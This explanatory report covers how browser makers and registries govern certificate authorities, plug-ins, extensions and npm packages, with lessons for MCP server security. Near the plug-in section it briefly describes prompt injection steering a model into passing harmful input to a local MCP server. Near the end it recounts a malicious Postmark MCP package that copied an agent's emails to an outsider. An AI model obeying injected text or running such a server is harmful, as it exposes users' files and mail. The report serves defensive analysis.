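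In January 2017, according to Symantec, an independent researcher named Andrew Ayer searched the logs and found about 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities. Google reported that by March the number of Symantec certificates in question had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec had also given at least four other organisations access that let them have certificates issued, and had not supervised those organisations properly.

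Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of Symantec's failures that Symantec confirmed was accurate, shows how one authority could extend the web's trust to others. Symantec gave the company UniCredit an intermediate certificate that could cover any domain, and let it continue without the required audits. Symantec also signed a certificate that apparently made browsers accept every certificate from the US government's internal system, which Mozilla had never accepted into its root store. Symantec seems not to have realised this until early 2016.

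Google decided not to remove Symantec immediately, partly because breaking so many sites would teach users to ignore security warnings. Its first proposal would have reduced the maximum age of Symantec certificates in steps, from 33 months to nine. One developer complained that the dates were too confusing, and another participant protested that the plan would hurt tens of thousands of innocent bystanders.

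The browser makers then agreed on a simpler timetable, which Google published in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Chrome 66, in April 2018, would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when compulsory logging began. Chrome 70, in October 2018, would reject nearly all the rest. Symantec sold its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert, instead of rebuilding it.

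DigiCert offered free replacements, but many site owners missed the deadline. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* (2018) reported that well over 1% of the million most popular sites still had an affected certificate that October, and Mozilla postponed its final step by one Firefox release. Google went ahead but showed the full-screen warnings to a small percentage of Chrome users first, according to its *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018). The process had taken 21 months from Ayer's discovery.

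### Removal without a break-in

By 2024 browser makers were removing authorities for a poor record alone. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (27 June 2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another large authority. *Chrome's Entrust Certificate Distrust* quotes Google's reasons: six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress.

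In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust blamed a misreading of the industry's rules and said its attempt to correct the problem had led to further errors unrelated to security. Mozilla nevertheless announced its own cut-off date on 31 July.

Google designed this removal to cause less disruption. Chrome would still accept certificates that Entrust had issued by 11 November 2024, so a site did not need a new authority until its existing certificate expired. PPC Land's *Chrome and Mozilla to distrust Entrust TLS certificates in late 2024* reports that Chrome would apply the cut-off to the earliest timestamp from a Certificate Transparency log. Because independent logs record these timestamps, an authority could not avoid the cut-off by backdating its certificates.

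In May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would also stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. Under Google's policy, an authority's value to Chrome users must exceed the risk of keeping it. DigiCert, a competitor of these companies, counted 14 authorities that major browsers had distrusted between 2011 and the Entrust decision.

### What gave browser makers their power

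A certificate is of little use to a public website if a major browser rejects it, so each of the few large browser makers can seriously damage an authority's business. But a browser maker takes a risk if it acts alone because, as Google noted in 2017, users tend to blame the browser when a site works everywhere else. Because only a few root stores matter, their owners could agree on a common plan for Symantec.

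The threat of exclusion was also credible because sites had alternatives. All authorities issue certificates in the same format, so a site can change authority without redesigning anything. The common standard made individual suppliers replaceable, much as Geer and colleagues had wanted for operating systems. Replacing them still took time, and browser makers had to wait longer when an authority served more sites. Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days but continued to trust some Symantec certificates for almost two years, although Symantec's failings had gone on for longer.

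Public certificate logs let anyone search for Symantec's mistakes, whereas the discovery of the DigiNotar attack had depended on a user whose browser had an extra check for Google's sites. But the logs do not stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, and they help only if someone checks them.

Browser makers now also use their position to set detailed rules. DigiCert has told customers that from September 2027 Chrome will allow each authority at most two active roots for website certificates. In July 2026 Chrome's root programme notified the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional that some of its intermediate certificates broke the programme's rules. The resulting incident report, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), is on Mozilla's public bug tracker. Public reports let outsiders check how an authority responds, but browser makers still write the rules for their own root stores and decide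 who has broken them.

### Heartbleed

Root stores gave browser makers no comparable control over the software on web servers. Many servers used OpenSSL, a free library that implements Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption protocol behind HTTPS. On 7 April 2014 the OpenSSL project disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in its released versions for just over two years.

The flaw was in an optional feature called Heartbeat, which lets one computer check whether another is still connected. The first computer sends some data and states its length, and the second sends the same data back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 65,000, and receive the byte followed by about 64 kilobytes of whatever came next in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the site's private key. The fix discards any message whose stated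 length exceeds its actual length.

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that 24–55% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites were initially vulnerable. The estimate is indirect because many sites had installed the fix before the first scan two days later. In that scan, 60% of HTTPS sites supported Heartbeat, and 91% of those ran web servers known to be affected, which gives the upper figure of 55%. The lower figure comes from older data on which sites supported newer versions of TLS, which OpenSSL had introduced together with Heartbeat. About 33% of sites supported them, and 73% of those ran affected servers, which gives 24%.

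The fault was in the OpenSSL library, not the TLS standard. Several other TLS libraries either handled Heartbeat correctly or did not support it, and Microsoft's web server was not vulnerable. Unlike in Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs did not share the mistake. Most OpenSSL users did not need Heartbeat, but they could not turn it off in a settings file. They had to rebuild the library without it or install the new version.

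All but five of the 100 most popular sites were safe within a day, and the rest within two. Among HTTPS sites in the top million, 11% were still vulnerable after two days and 3% almost two months later, with little progress after the first two weeks. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of attacks before the disclosure in the network traffic they examined, but the first attempts came less than 24 hours afterwards.

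Central operators greatly affected how quickly servers were repaired. Ten networks, most of them belonging to hosting or cloud companies, contained 57% of the vulnerable HTTPS servers but only about 9% of all HTTPS servers. When a few of these companies updated their machines on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all HTTPS servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a single day. Three weeks after the disclosure, the researchers began notifying the operators of the remaining vulnerable servers, in two waves so that they could compare operators they had notified with those they had not. Notification increased patching by 47%.

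Installing the new version stopped further leaks, but an attacker who had already copied a private key could still impersonate the site. To recover fully, the operator had to create a new key, obtain a certificate for it and revoke the old certificate. Of the popular sites still vulnerable two days after disclosure, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, although 73% of the vulnerable servers detected that day had been repaired. Of the sites that replaced their certificates, 14% reused the old key, which gave them no added protection, and only 19% revoked the old certificate.

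These figures leave out the most diligent operators, who had probably finished before the first scan. But *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) also found that, three weeks after the disclosure, more than 73% of vulnerable certificates had not been replaced and more than 87% had not been revoked. Revocations fell sharply at weekends, even just after the disclosure, which suggests that people were doing the work by hand.

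Revocation was also expensive. When the content-delivery company Cloudflare revoked all its customers' certificates, its certificate authority's list of revoked certificates grew from 2 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes. Cloudflare estimated that distributing the longer list would cost about $400,000 a month.

A flaw in a widely used MCP library could cause the same two problems. Developers might install a corrected version within days, but any leaked passwords or access tokens would keep working until someone replaced them.

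### Why HTTPS took so long to spread

Most of the web was still unencrypted when Heartbleed appeared. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 45% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the browser company Netscape developed the original encryption protocol in the 1990s. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, then published TLS in 1999 and a specification for HTTPS in 2000. For years sites used HTTPS mainly for payments, where the card industry required it. In 2017 half of the most popular sites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller sites did not support HTTPS.

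Certificates cost money and were hard to install, even for people with technical training. A small site lost little by not encrypting, because its visitors bore most of the risk of eavesdropping and browsers treated unencrypted connections as normal.

Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, made certificates free and easy to obtain. Browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, which put pressure on sites that had not switched. The US government also required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed because they came within a few years of each other. The browser warnings, however, came from the same few companies that control the root stores.

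Other improvements to the internet have spread even more slowly. IPv6, a 1998 replacement for the internet's addressing system, reached only around 50% of users by October 2026. It does not work directly with the older version, so early adopters had to pay to run both. DNSSEC, introduced in 2005, adds digital signatures to the directory that translates domain names into internet addresses, and its adoption is still below 10%. It brings little benefit until many others have adopted it. The same is true of the system for verifying routes in the Border Gateway Protocol, which only recently reached 50% coverage.

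Bucknall and colleagues conclude that security becomes harder to add as a protocol spreads, because developers must make each change work with more existing software and persuade more people to adopt it. They see early signs of this in MCP, which, for compatibility, still supports an older way of registering clients. However, they chose examples in which adoption was slow, and they do not claim to have measured a security deficit in MCP. MCP's maintainers may also be able to move faster than the web did, since they updated all four main SDKs on the day of the July 2026 release.

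They suggest that MCP could copy what worked for HTTPS. Free automated tools could scan and certify servers, the official SDKs could warn users before an agent connects to an unverified server, and governments or large companies could require certification for critical uses. But someone would first have to define the protections and add them to the specification, which nobody has yet done for many of MCP's critical security features.

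## Browser plug-ins and extension stores

Browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust and how far to trust programs that other companies add to the browser. The early programs, called plug-ins, ran with all the user's rights. Criminals attacked Flash, a plug-in on nearly every desktop computer, for years before browser makers jointly retired it. Extensions took over much of the plug-ins' role. They have narrower permissions and mostly come from a store run by the browser maker. Google can remove a malicious extension from the browsers of everyone who installed it, but it has often been slow to find one, and automatic updates have sometimes delivered the malicious code.

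### Plug-ins with the user's full rights

The Netscape Plug-in API (NPAPI), from the 1990s, let a browser load other companies' software to show content it could not handle itself. Chromium Blog's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013) credits these plug-ins with first bringing audio and video to a mass audience on the web. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had an equivalent, ActiveX. Both ran native code, which is free of the limits a browser places on a web page's scripts.

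Google's *NPAPI Plugins*, a 2009 guide for developers, warned that plug-in code had "the full permissions of the current user". Chrome did not sandbox the code (confine it to a restricted environment), so a malicious web page could use a flaw in a video player to install software on the visitor's computer. Internet Explorer could show who had signed an ActiveX program and ask the user whether to install it, but the signature only identified the publisher and did not limit what the program could do.

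A local MCP server has much the same rights today. The host starts it under the user's account, and unless someone adds a sandbox, it can read any file that the user can.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Early browsers ran plug-ins inside their own process, so a faulty plug-in could crash the browser. A local MCP server runs as a separate process, which the operating system can confine more easily. Any web page could also send data straight to a plug-in, whereas an attacker usually has to go through the host to reach a local MCP server, for instance by using prompt injection to make the model pass on a harmful input. Nearly everyone had the same Flash program, while MCP users choose among thousands of servers. An SDK that many of those servers share is a closer parallel to Flash.

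### The rise and retirement of Flash

Adobe's Flash Player, which ran animations, games and video, was clearly very common. Adobe's *Flash Player penetration* cites a 2009 survey that found it on 99.0% of internet-connected desktop computers in mature markets, compared with 80% for Java. Alphr's *99% Flash Player Penetration* (2009) had already questioned Adobe's 99% figure, partly because it relied on a two-year-old forecast of the number of PCs. The figure also included anyone who could play content made for Flash 7, although only about 55% had the latest version, Flash 10.

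CVEfeed, a database of software flaws, lists 1,085 in Flash Player, including 36 that the US cybersecurity agency CISA records as actively exploited. According to HotHardware's *Adobe Flash Finished 2015 With Over 300 Exploits Discovered*, 316 bugs were found and fixed in 2015 alone, about six a week.

Each year, the security company Recorded Future ranked the ten vulnerabilities that criminals exploited most. Flash accounted for eight of them in 2015, six in 2016 and three in 2017. Researchers still identified 63 flaws in Flash in 2017, 57 of them critical. Recorded Future thought that criminals had lost interest mainly because fewer people used Flash, which fits the argument that attackers prefer software with many users. Microsoft products accounted for the other seven vulnerabilities in the 2017 list, which suggests that retiring one target partly diverts attackers to another.

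Browser makers first tried to make Flash safer. Google began to include it with Chrome so that Chrome's automatic updates would also deliver Adobe's security fixes (Chromium Blog, 2010). In 2013 Google announced that it would phase out NPAPI, which it called a leading cause of hangs, crashes and security incidents, but it waited for use to fall. *The Final Countdown for NPAPI* (Schuh, 2014) shows that the monthly launch rate for the Java plug-in fell from 8.9% to 3.7% in 13 months. Under Schuh's timetable, Chrome would turn NPAPI off by default in April 2015 and remove it that September. Firefox dropped other NPAPI plug-ins in 2017 but made an exception for Flash, according to gHacks' *Mozilla plans to drop Flash support in Firefox 84 (December 2020)*. Chrome still had Flash too, because it used its own built-in version.

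The restrictions on Flash itself began in July 2015, when Firefox blocked it over security flaws Adobe had not yet fixed, as Vanian (2016) reports. According to Chromium's *Flash Roadmap*, Chrome began to pause less important Flash content in September 2015 and to favour HTML5, the web's built-in replacement, in December 2016. By October 2017 it was due to ask permission the first time a user visited any site that needed Flash.

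In July 2017 Adobe announced that it would end support for Flash in 2020, and Fortune (2017) reported that other large technology companies backed the plan. Mozilla had worked with Adobe and other browser makers on the timetable, and published a guide to help site owners switch. Chrome planned to turn Flash off by default from July 2019. Adobe ended support on 31 December 2020 and blocked Flash content from 12 January 2021. Two weeks later Firefox removed Flash, with no setting to turn it back on, as Mozilla's *Ending Firefox support for Flash* (2020) had announced. Chrome removed it the same month.

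Removing Flash took five and a half years from the first block in Firefox, much longer than removing Symantec's certificates, partly because replacing Flash could mean rebuilding a game or video player. Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome* reports that the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a site with Flash each day fell from 80% to 17% in the three years to July 2017. Browser restrictions probably contributed to this fall, but so did the iPhone, which never supported Flash. Browser makers could remove Flash without breaking most of the web because sites had alternatives and several years' notice.

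### Extensions and declared permissions

An extension is a small program, such as an ad blocker or password manager, written in the same languages as web pages. Chrome's extension system came from research on how to limit the damage such programs can do. *Web Security Research* describes an analysis of 25 popular Firefox extensions, 88% of which did not need all the privileges available to them. The researchers proposed giving each extension only the privileges it needed and isolating its parts from one another. Google adopted their design.

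Each extension includes a manifest, a file that lists the browser functions and websites the extension requests access to. An extension that changes the colours of one news site might request access to that site alone. In Anderson's terms, the manifest fills in one row of the permission table, and the browser acts as the reference monitor.

Browser extension permissions have the same weakness as a gateway that allows an agent to read files and send email. A password manager has to read login pages, so its permissions also allow it to steal passwords. Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ* explains that an extension's ability to read passwords or emails is usually not a bug, because extensions may use whatever data their permissions cover.

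The Chrome Web Store adds a check on who gets those permissions. Google reviews extensions before publication and can take them down later. Since version 117, Chrome has also used the store's labels to disable malware already installed, according to *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024). Users of other browsers based on the same code as Chrome, such as Brave, can install extensions from the store, so Google's decisions affect them too.

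### How much malware gets through

*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) reports that Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions over three years, nearly 10% of all those that developers submitted. Google removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation, but fewer than 100 that escaped immediate detection reached more than 50 million users. A reviewer can therefore stop nearly all malicious submissions and still leave many people exposed.

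Later studies by outside researchers found much longer delays. Moreno and colleagues tracked 366,617 extensions from 2020 to 2024 and found that those Google eventually labelled as malware stayed in the store for a median of 282 days. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, measured an average of 380 days between a malicious extension's last update and its removal. These results are compatible with Google's figure of 25 minutes because they largely concern different extensions. Moreno and colleagues checked the store once a day, so they would have missed most extensions that Google removed within minutes.

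Estimates of how common malware is also depend on what researchers count. By March 2024, Google had taken down about 41% of the extensions that Moreno and colleagues collected, but it labelled only 5,647 of them, or 1.5%, as malware. Many of the others were near-identical wallpaper extensions, which break a rule against repetitive content. Hsu and colleagues counted 280 million users of malicious extensions over three years, though anyone with two such extensions counts twice. Google responded that malware accounted for less than 1%, according to Techzine's *‘Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store’*. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) cites a much higher share from a 2021 analysis by the security company Cato, which judged 87 of 551 Chrome extensions on its customers' networks malicious.

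Permissions give reviewers some help, since malicious extensions requested a median of four browser functions, compared with one for harmless extensions. But many harmless extensions asked to run on every website, so broad access is a poor test of bad intent. Hsu and colleagues suspect that malware authors avoid that request because it leads to a closer review. A quarter of malicious extensions instead listed at least 198 addresses separately, and the most common were Google's own sites. Users' ratings didn't help, since the median was almost five out of five for both malicious and harmless extensions.

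Google also seems to have missed the obvious check of comparing extensions with ones it had already removed. Moreno and colleagues estimate that 86% of extensions in rule-breaking groups appeared after Google had removed a very similar one. Their matching tool was right about 83% of the time in tests, so the exact share is uncertain. But Hsu and colleagues found the same problem in a group of nine screenshot extensions with identical background code. Google removed three of them for policy violations, weeks apart, although none of the three had changed in the meantime.

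Removing an extension from one store does not protect users of another. Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026), in *Two Heads are Better Than One*, found 11 malicious extensions in Microsoft's Edge browser store that Google had already removed from its own store as malware. They had almost 134,000 users and remained available for an average of 551 days after Google's removal. The researchers reported seven that were still malicious and available on 16 December 2025, and Microsoft confirmed and removed five within a day. Google has made its reasons for some removals public, so Microsoft could have checked for matching extensions much earlier.

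### Cyberhaven and automatic updates

Review before installation offers limited protection if a trustworthy extension later changes. Chrome installs updates automatically and asks the user again only if the new version needs permissions that trigger a new warning. This gets security fixes to people who would never install them by hand, but an attacker who controls a developer's store account can distribute malicious updates the same way. In 2017 attackers compromised eight extensions with more than 4.8 million users in total and stole login details through them.

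Cyberhaven, which sells software to prevent data leaks, suffered such an attack in December 2024. On Christmas Eve an employee received an email that appeared to come from the Chrome Web Store and warned that Google might remove the company's extension. A link in the email led to a genuine Google page for OAuth, a web standard that lets users give one program limited access to another service. The employee approved an application that the attacker controlled, which gave it permission to publish new versions of the extension. Multi-factor authentication on the employee's account did not prevent this because the employee had granted the access.

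The attacker uploaded a malicious version, which passed Google's review and went out early on 25 December. It could steal session cookies, the small files that keep users logged in to websites, and it mainly targeted Facebook advertising accounts. The extension had about 400,000 users, though only browsers that updated during the attack received the malicious code. Cyberhaven discovered it late that evening, removed it within an hour, and sent out a clean version through automatic updates. As with Heartbleed, the fix could not protect credentials that had already been stolen, so Cyberhaven told customers to replace their passwords and access tokens. Researchers soon linked the attack to a wider campaign against more than 30 extensions with about 2.6 million users.

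The permissions and the store both worked as designed in this case. The extension had legitimate access to sensitive data, and the new version came from the developer's account. Delaying the update for most users could have limited the damage, but it would also have delayed urgent fixes. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025), which screened 5,551 extensions, treats a recent update as one of many warning signs. It also checks whether an extension fetches code from an outside server, which lets the developer change what the extension does after Google has reviewed it.

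### The dispute over Manifest V3

Google released Manifest V3, a new set of rules for Chrome extensions, in November 2020. Among other changes, it requires developers to include all of an extension's code in the package they submit. This makes review more meaningful, because an extension can no longer pass review and then download harmful code. Few critics objected to this aim.

The dispute was mostly about ad blockers. Through the old interface, an extension could examine each request the browser was about to send, such as one for an advertisement, and decide whether to block it. Manifest V3 removed this ability from most extensions. They now give Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome does the blocking. Google argued that this was faster and more private, because an ad blocker would not need to see everything a user did online. In 2019 it said that 42% of the malicious extensions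 it had found since January 2018 used the old interface.

Raymond Hill, developer of the ad blocker uBlock Origin, objected that a fixed list of rules could not replace a program that determines what to block, and that Google's proposed limit on the number of rules was too low. Google later raised the limit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the change would do little for security, because extensions could still watch requests even if they could not block them. This is a strong reply to the 42% figure, since an extension can steal data just by watching requests.

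Google also had a financial interest in restricting ad blockers. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned about three-quarters of its 2024 revenue from advertising, and Hsu and colleagues found that five of the ten most popular Chrome extensions were content blockers. This does not prove that Google's security reasons were insincere. But Google could have banned outside code without restricting ad blockers, as Mozilla showed by adopting Manifest V3 in Firefox while keeping the old blocking interface.

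The practical effect on users may be smaller than critics feared. In 2025 researchers at Goethe University Frankfurt compared ad blockers built for the old and new rules and found no significant loss in how well the newer ones blocked ads or trackers. Their test could not show how well developers could respond to new kinds of advertising, one of Hill's main concerns.

Google finished disabling the old extensions in Chrome in mid-2025. People who wanted the full version of uBlock Origin had to change browsers, because Google controlled both Chrome and the rules for its extensions. An AI company that ran both a popular MCP host and its main catalogue of servers could face a similar conflict of interest, for example when deciding whether to restrict a server that competes with one of its own products.

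## The npm package registry

npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, has always let developers publish immediately, whereas Google reviews extensions before people can install them from the Chrome Web Store. Most npm packages are parts for other programs, so one bad release can reach people who have never heard of the package. GitHub, which runs npm, can remove a package for everyone and set the rules for publishing. It has tightened those rules repeatedly since September 2025, when a worm began to spread through stolen credentials, but later versions of the worm have bypassed them.

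### Packages that nobody chose

A JavaScript project lists the packages it needs in a file called `package.json`. Each of those packages has its own list, and the npm program installs everything on all of them. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped these dependencies for the 676,539 packages on npm in April 2018. The average package listed 2.8 others but depended on about 80, counting the dependencies of its dependencies. About 40 maintainers, the people with the right to publish new versions, controlled those 80 packages. A project that lists several packages can easily end up installing hundreds.

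All this code runs with the same permissions as the program that uses it. On a developer's computer or a server, a package meant only to format dates can also read files and send them elsewhere. Until July 2026, npm also let packages run their own scripts by default during installation.

Zimmermann and colleagues defined a package's "reach" as the number of other packages that depend on it, directly or indirectly. Each of the top five packages reached between 134,774 and 166,086 others, about a fifth to a quarter of the registry. To estimate how many accounts an attacker would need to compromise, the researchers built a group of maintainers one at a time, each time adding the maintainer whose packages reached the most packages not yet counted. Twenty accounts were enough to reach more than half the registry. This method does not always find the smallest group, so an attacker might need fewer.

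A package's reach is an upper limit on the damage a malicious release can do. Developers can use a lock file, which makes npm install the same versions each time, so they do not get a malicious release until they update. Lock files also delay security fixes.

The concentration also helps defenders. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that vetting about 140 maintainers could halve the risk from hijacked accounts. Vetting the code would take much more work, because a single new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would contain over 100,000 changed lines.

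### left-pad: a package disappears

The best-known npm failure began with a dispute over a package name, not an attack. In 2016 the messaging company Kik wanted the name "kik", which belonged to the developer Azer Koçulu, and npm sided with the company. On 22 March Koçulu withdrew that package and 272 others. One of them was left-pad, an 11-line function that adds characters to the start of a piece of text. InfoQ's *NPM was Broken for 2.5 Hours* (2016) lists Babel, Ember and React Native, all widely used programming tools, among the projects that broke.

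According to npm, hundreds of installations a minute began to fail. Within ten minutes, another developer published an identical left-pad as version 1.0.0, but some projects relied on a package that required exactly version 0.0.3. npm restored the old version from a backup, ending the disruption after two and a half hours.

npm then limited developers' right to withdraw packages. BTW Media describes the original rule, which allowed developers to do so themselves only within 24 hours of publication, and says the limit is now generally 72 hours. npm also promised to put placeholders on the names of withdrawn packages that others depended on. Without them, an attacker could have claimed an abandoned name and sent malicious code to every project that still asked for it.

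### event-stream: a new maintainer

In 2018 an attacker persuaded the maintainer of event-stream to hand over the package. It had about two million downloads a week, according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* by Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues. On 9 September the attacker released a version that depended on flatmap-stream, a package that contained malicious code.

The target was Copay, a bitcoin wallet. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the attacker encrypted the harmful code with the description of Copay's package as the key, so the code could decrypt itself only when Copay's developers built their app. Inside the finished app, it stole private keys from accounts with more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. For everyone else who installed event-stream, the package worked normally.

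A user noticed the strange dependency on 20 November, 72 days after the release, according to Snyk, a security company. npm learned of it on 26 November, removed the malicious versions that day and took control of event-stream. The package reached 5,466 others, and Zimmermann and colleagues counted 1,165 packages with at least as much reach, so attackers had many comparable targets.

### Shai-Hulud: stolen credentials that spread a worm

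Programs that publish packages to npm identify themselves with a token, a long code that works like a password. Anyone who steals a token can publish new versions of every package it covers. The Shai-Hulud worm automated this theft. When a developer installed an infected package, a script searched the computer for npm tokens and other credentials. The worm then used the tokens to publish infected versions of that developer's packages, each of which could infect more developers.

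GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September 2025. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that the company removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* counts 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions, so GitHub's figure may refer to versions. Because every infected package had to pass through npm to spread, GitHub could interrupt the worm without access to the infected computers.

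A second wave followed that November. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes new features in the malware that let attackers control infected machines remotely, steal more kinds of credentials and destroy data. GitHub also warned that attackers could save stolen tokens and resume their attacks weeks or months later.

### How GitHub changed the rules

GitHub's September 2025 plan had three main parts:

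- Maintainers who publish from their own computers would have to use two-factor login. GitHub would also replace one-time codes, which people can be tricked into typing on a fake site, with security keys or similar methods that work only on the real one.
- Publishing tokens would expire after seven days, so a thief could not keep them for long.
- More projects would use trusted publishing, which needs no stored npm token. The service that builds a package proves to npm which project and workflow (a set of automated steps) it is running. npm then gives it a credential that soon expires.

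A package can also carry signed provenance, a statement of which source code and workflow produced it. In March 2026 an attacker with a stolen token published malicious versions of axios, a library with over 100 million downloads a week. The malicious versions lacked the usual provenance, which helped reveal that something was wrong.

GitHub added further protections in 2026. Staged publishing, available since May, holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with two-factor login, but projects have to opt in. Version 12 of the npm program, released on 8 July, no longer runs install scripts unless the developer has approved them. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, now waits three days before it proposes a new version, except for security fixes. GitHub also blocks important npm accounts from publishing for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery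 code (GitHub, 2026).

GitHub has introduced its stricter login rules slowly to avoid breaking developers' automated systems. In May 2026, after a series of attacks known as Mini Shai-Hulud, npm reset the tokens that bypass two-factor login, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*, but did not abolish them. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) gives January 2027 as the target for ending direct publishing with these tokens, 16 months after the original plan.

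### ChainDrop and the limits of provenance

In about six minutes on 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of web development tools. Vulners' *Malware in @tanstack/* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026) says that the attackers used the project's own trusted publishing system.

A larger attack followed on 4 August. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, traces it to the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a popular data-storage library. The attacker added malicious code to keyv's source and created a release. The project's normal workflow then built the package and published it with valid provenance. The provenance statement was accurate, but it could not show whether the maintainer had authorised the change.

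The attacker also added a test that treated the malicious install script as an intended feature, then deleted the test shortly before the release. The library's working code was unchanged, so the package behaved normally.

The first infected version of keyv appeared at 09:35 UTC. The first public warning came 43 minutes later, and npm began removing packages at 10:39. By 13:20 the attack had infected 2,212 versions of 444 packages. The attacker had released 11 of those packages through the maintainer's own projects, and the worm had used stolen credentials to infect the other 433. That evening, Likhith found two infected versions still available as the latest release.

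*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the combined monthly installs of the affected packages. That figure overstates how many people received the worm, because npm counts downloads of all versions of a package and many projects were locked to older ones.

Replacing stolen credentials was also risky. Likhith warned that the worm installed a program that would run an attacker's code when the victim revoked a stolen GitHub token. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the installer for that program in its sample but no code that would start it. Either way, victims had good reason to remove the worm before changing their credentials, since it could have stolen the new ones.

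The following table considers how far each protection would have helped if every maintainer and user had adopted it.

| Protection | event-stream, 2018 | Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | keyv release, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login for publishing, with no bypass | No, the attacker was the official maintainer | Yes, a stolen token would not have been enough | No, the project's own workflow published it |
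| Seven-day tokens | No | Partly, since the worm could use a token at once | No, the attacker did not need an npm token |
| Trusted publishing only | No | Largely, since there would have been no npm tokens to steal | No |
| Signed provenance | No | It could have exposed versions published outside the usual workflow | No, the provenance was valid |
| Staged publishing | No, the attacker could approve the release | Yes, unless a maintainer approved it by mistake | Probably, for the same reason |
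| No install scripts by default | No, the code ran during Copay's build | Yes, it would have blocked the worm's usual route | Yes, for people who only installed the package |
| Three-day delay | No, detection took 72 days | Probably | Yes, the first warning came within an hour |

npm 12 had been available for almost four weeks when ChainDrop began, yet the worm still spread through install scripts. A new default protects only people who have the new version and have not approved the script. The three-day delay works best against a fast, noisy attack such as a worm. An attacker who can wait, as the one behind event-stream did, has less to fear from it.

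Trusted publishing also had a flaw. Rojas (2026), in *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8*, reports that npm checked the name of a project's GitHub repository but not its permanent ID. If the owner abandoned a repository, an attacker could claim the old name and publish to packages that still trusted it, much as npm had feared with package names after left-pad. In October 2026 researchers found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, but Rojas reports no attacks on them. Smith (2026), in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*, explains that npm now cancels any trusted publishing setup that has not produced a release within 48 hours.

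### What scanning misses

GitHub says it scans every package version for malware. Developers publish more than 30,000 packages a day, and hundreds of them are malicious. A person confirms each detection before GitHub acts, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt about 300 legitimate releases a day.

Most malicious packages attract few users. Databricks, a data company, studied about 5,400 of them from December 2025 to October 2026. Hijacked versions of legitimate packages made up 7% of the total but more than 99% of the recorded downloads, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. As in the Chrome Web Store, a high detection rate can still leave many people exposed.

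npm's scanning can miss even known malware. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that four releases containing a version of the worm that researchers had already documented passed the scanning in September 2026. The following month, the official package of Tensorlake, a software company, carried a similar worm. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes that worm as using the same cycle of stealing credentials and republishing as ChainDrop.

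GitHub has since released a preview of a package firewall. It sits between the public registry and an organisation's computers and coding agents, and inspects each request before a package arrives. Rojas notes that coding agents now install many packages themselves, so there may be no person checking the list of files first.

### MCP servers from npm

Local MCP servers are part of this supply chain. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) identifies npm and Python's package tools as the main ways to distribute these servers. A host often starts a server with the `npx` command, which downloads an npm package if necessary and runs it. The server can then read the user's files and any passwords or tokens the host has passed to it.

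In September 2025, the 16th version of an unofficial MCP package for Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, began copying users' emails to an outsider. The first 15 versions had been harmless. Stricter login rules would not have stopped the malicious version, because the package's own publisher released it. Blocking install scripts would not have helped either, since the harmful code ran when an agent sent an email. The agent's request would have looked ordinary to a gateway that checked tool calls, because the server added the extra recipient afterwards. Users who had locked an earlier version were safe.

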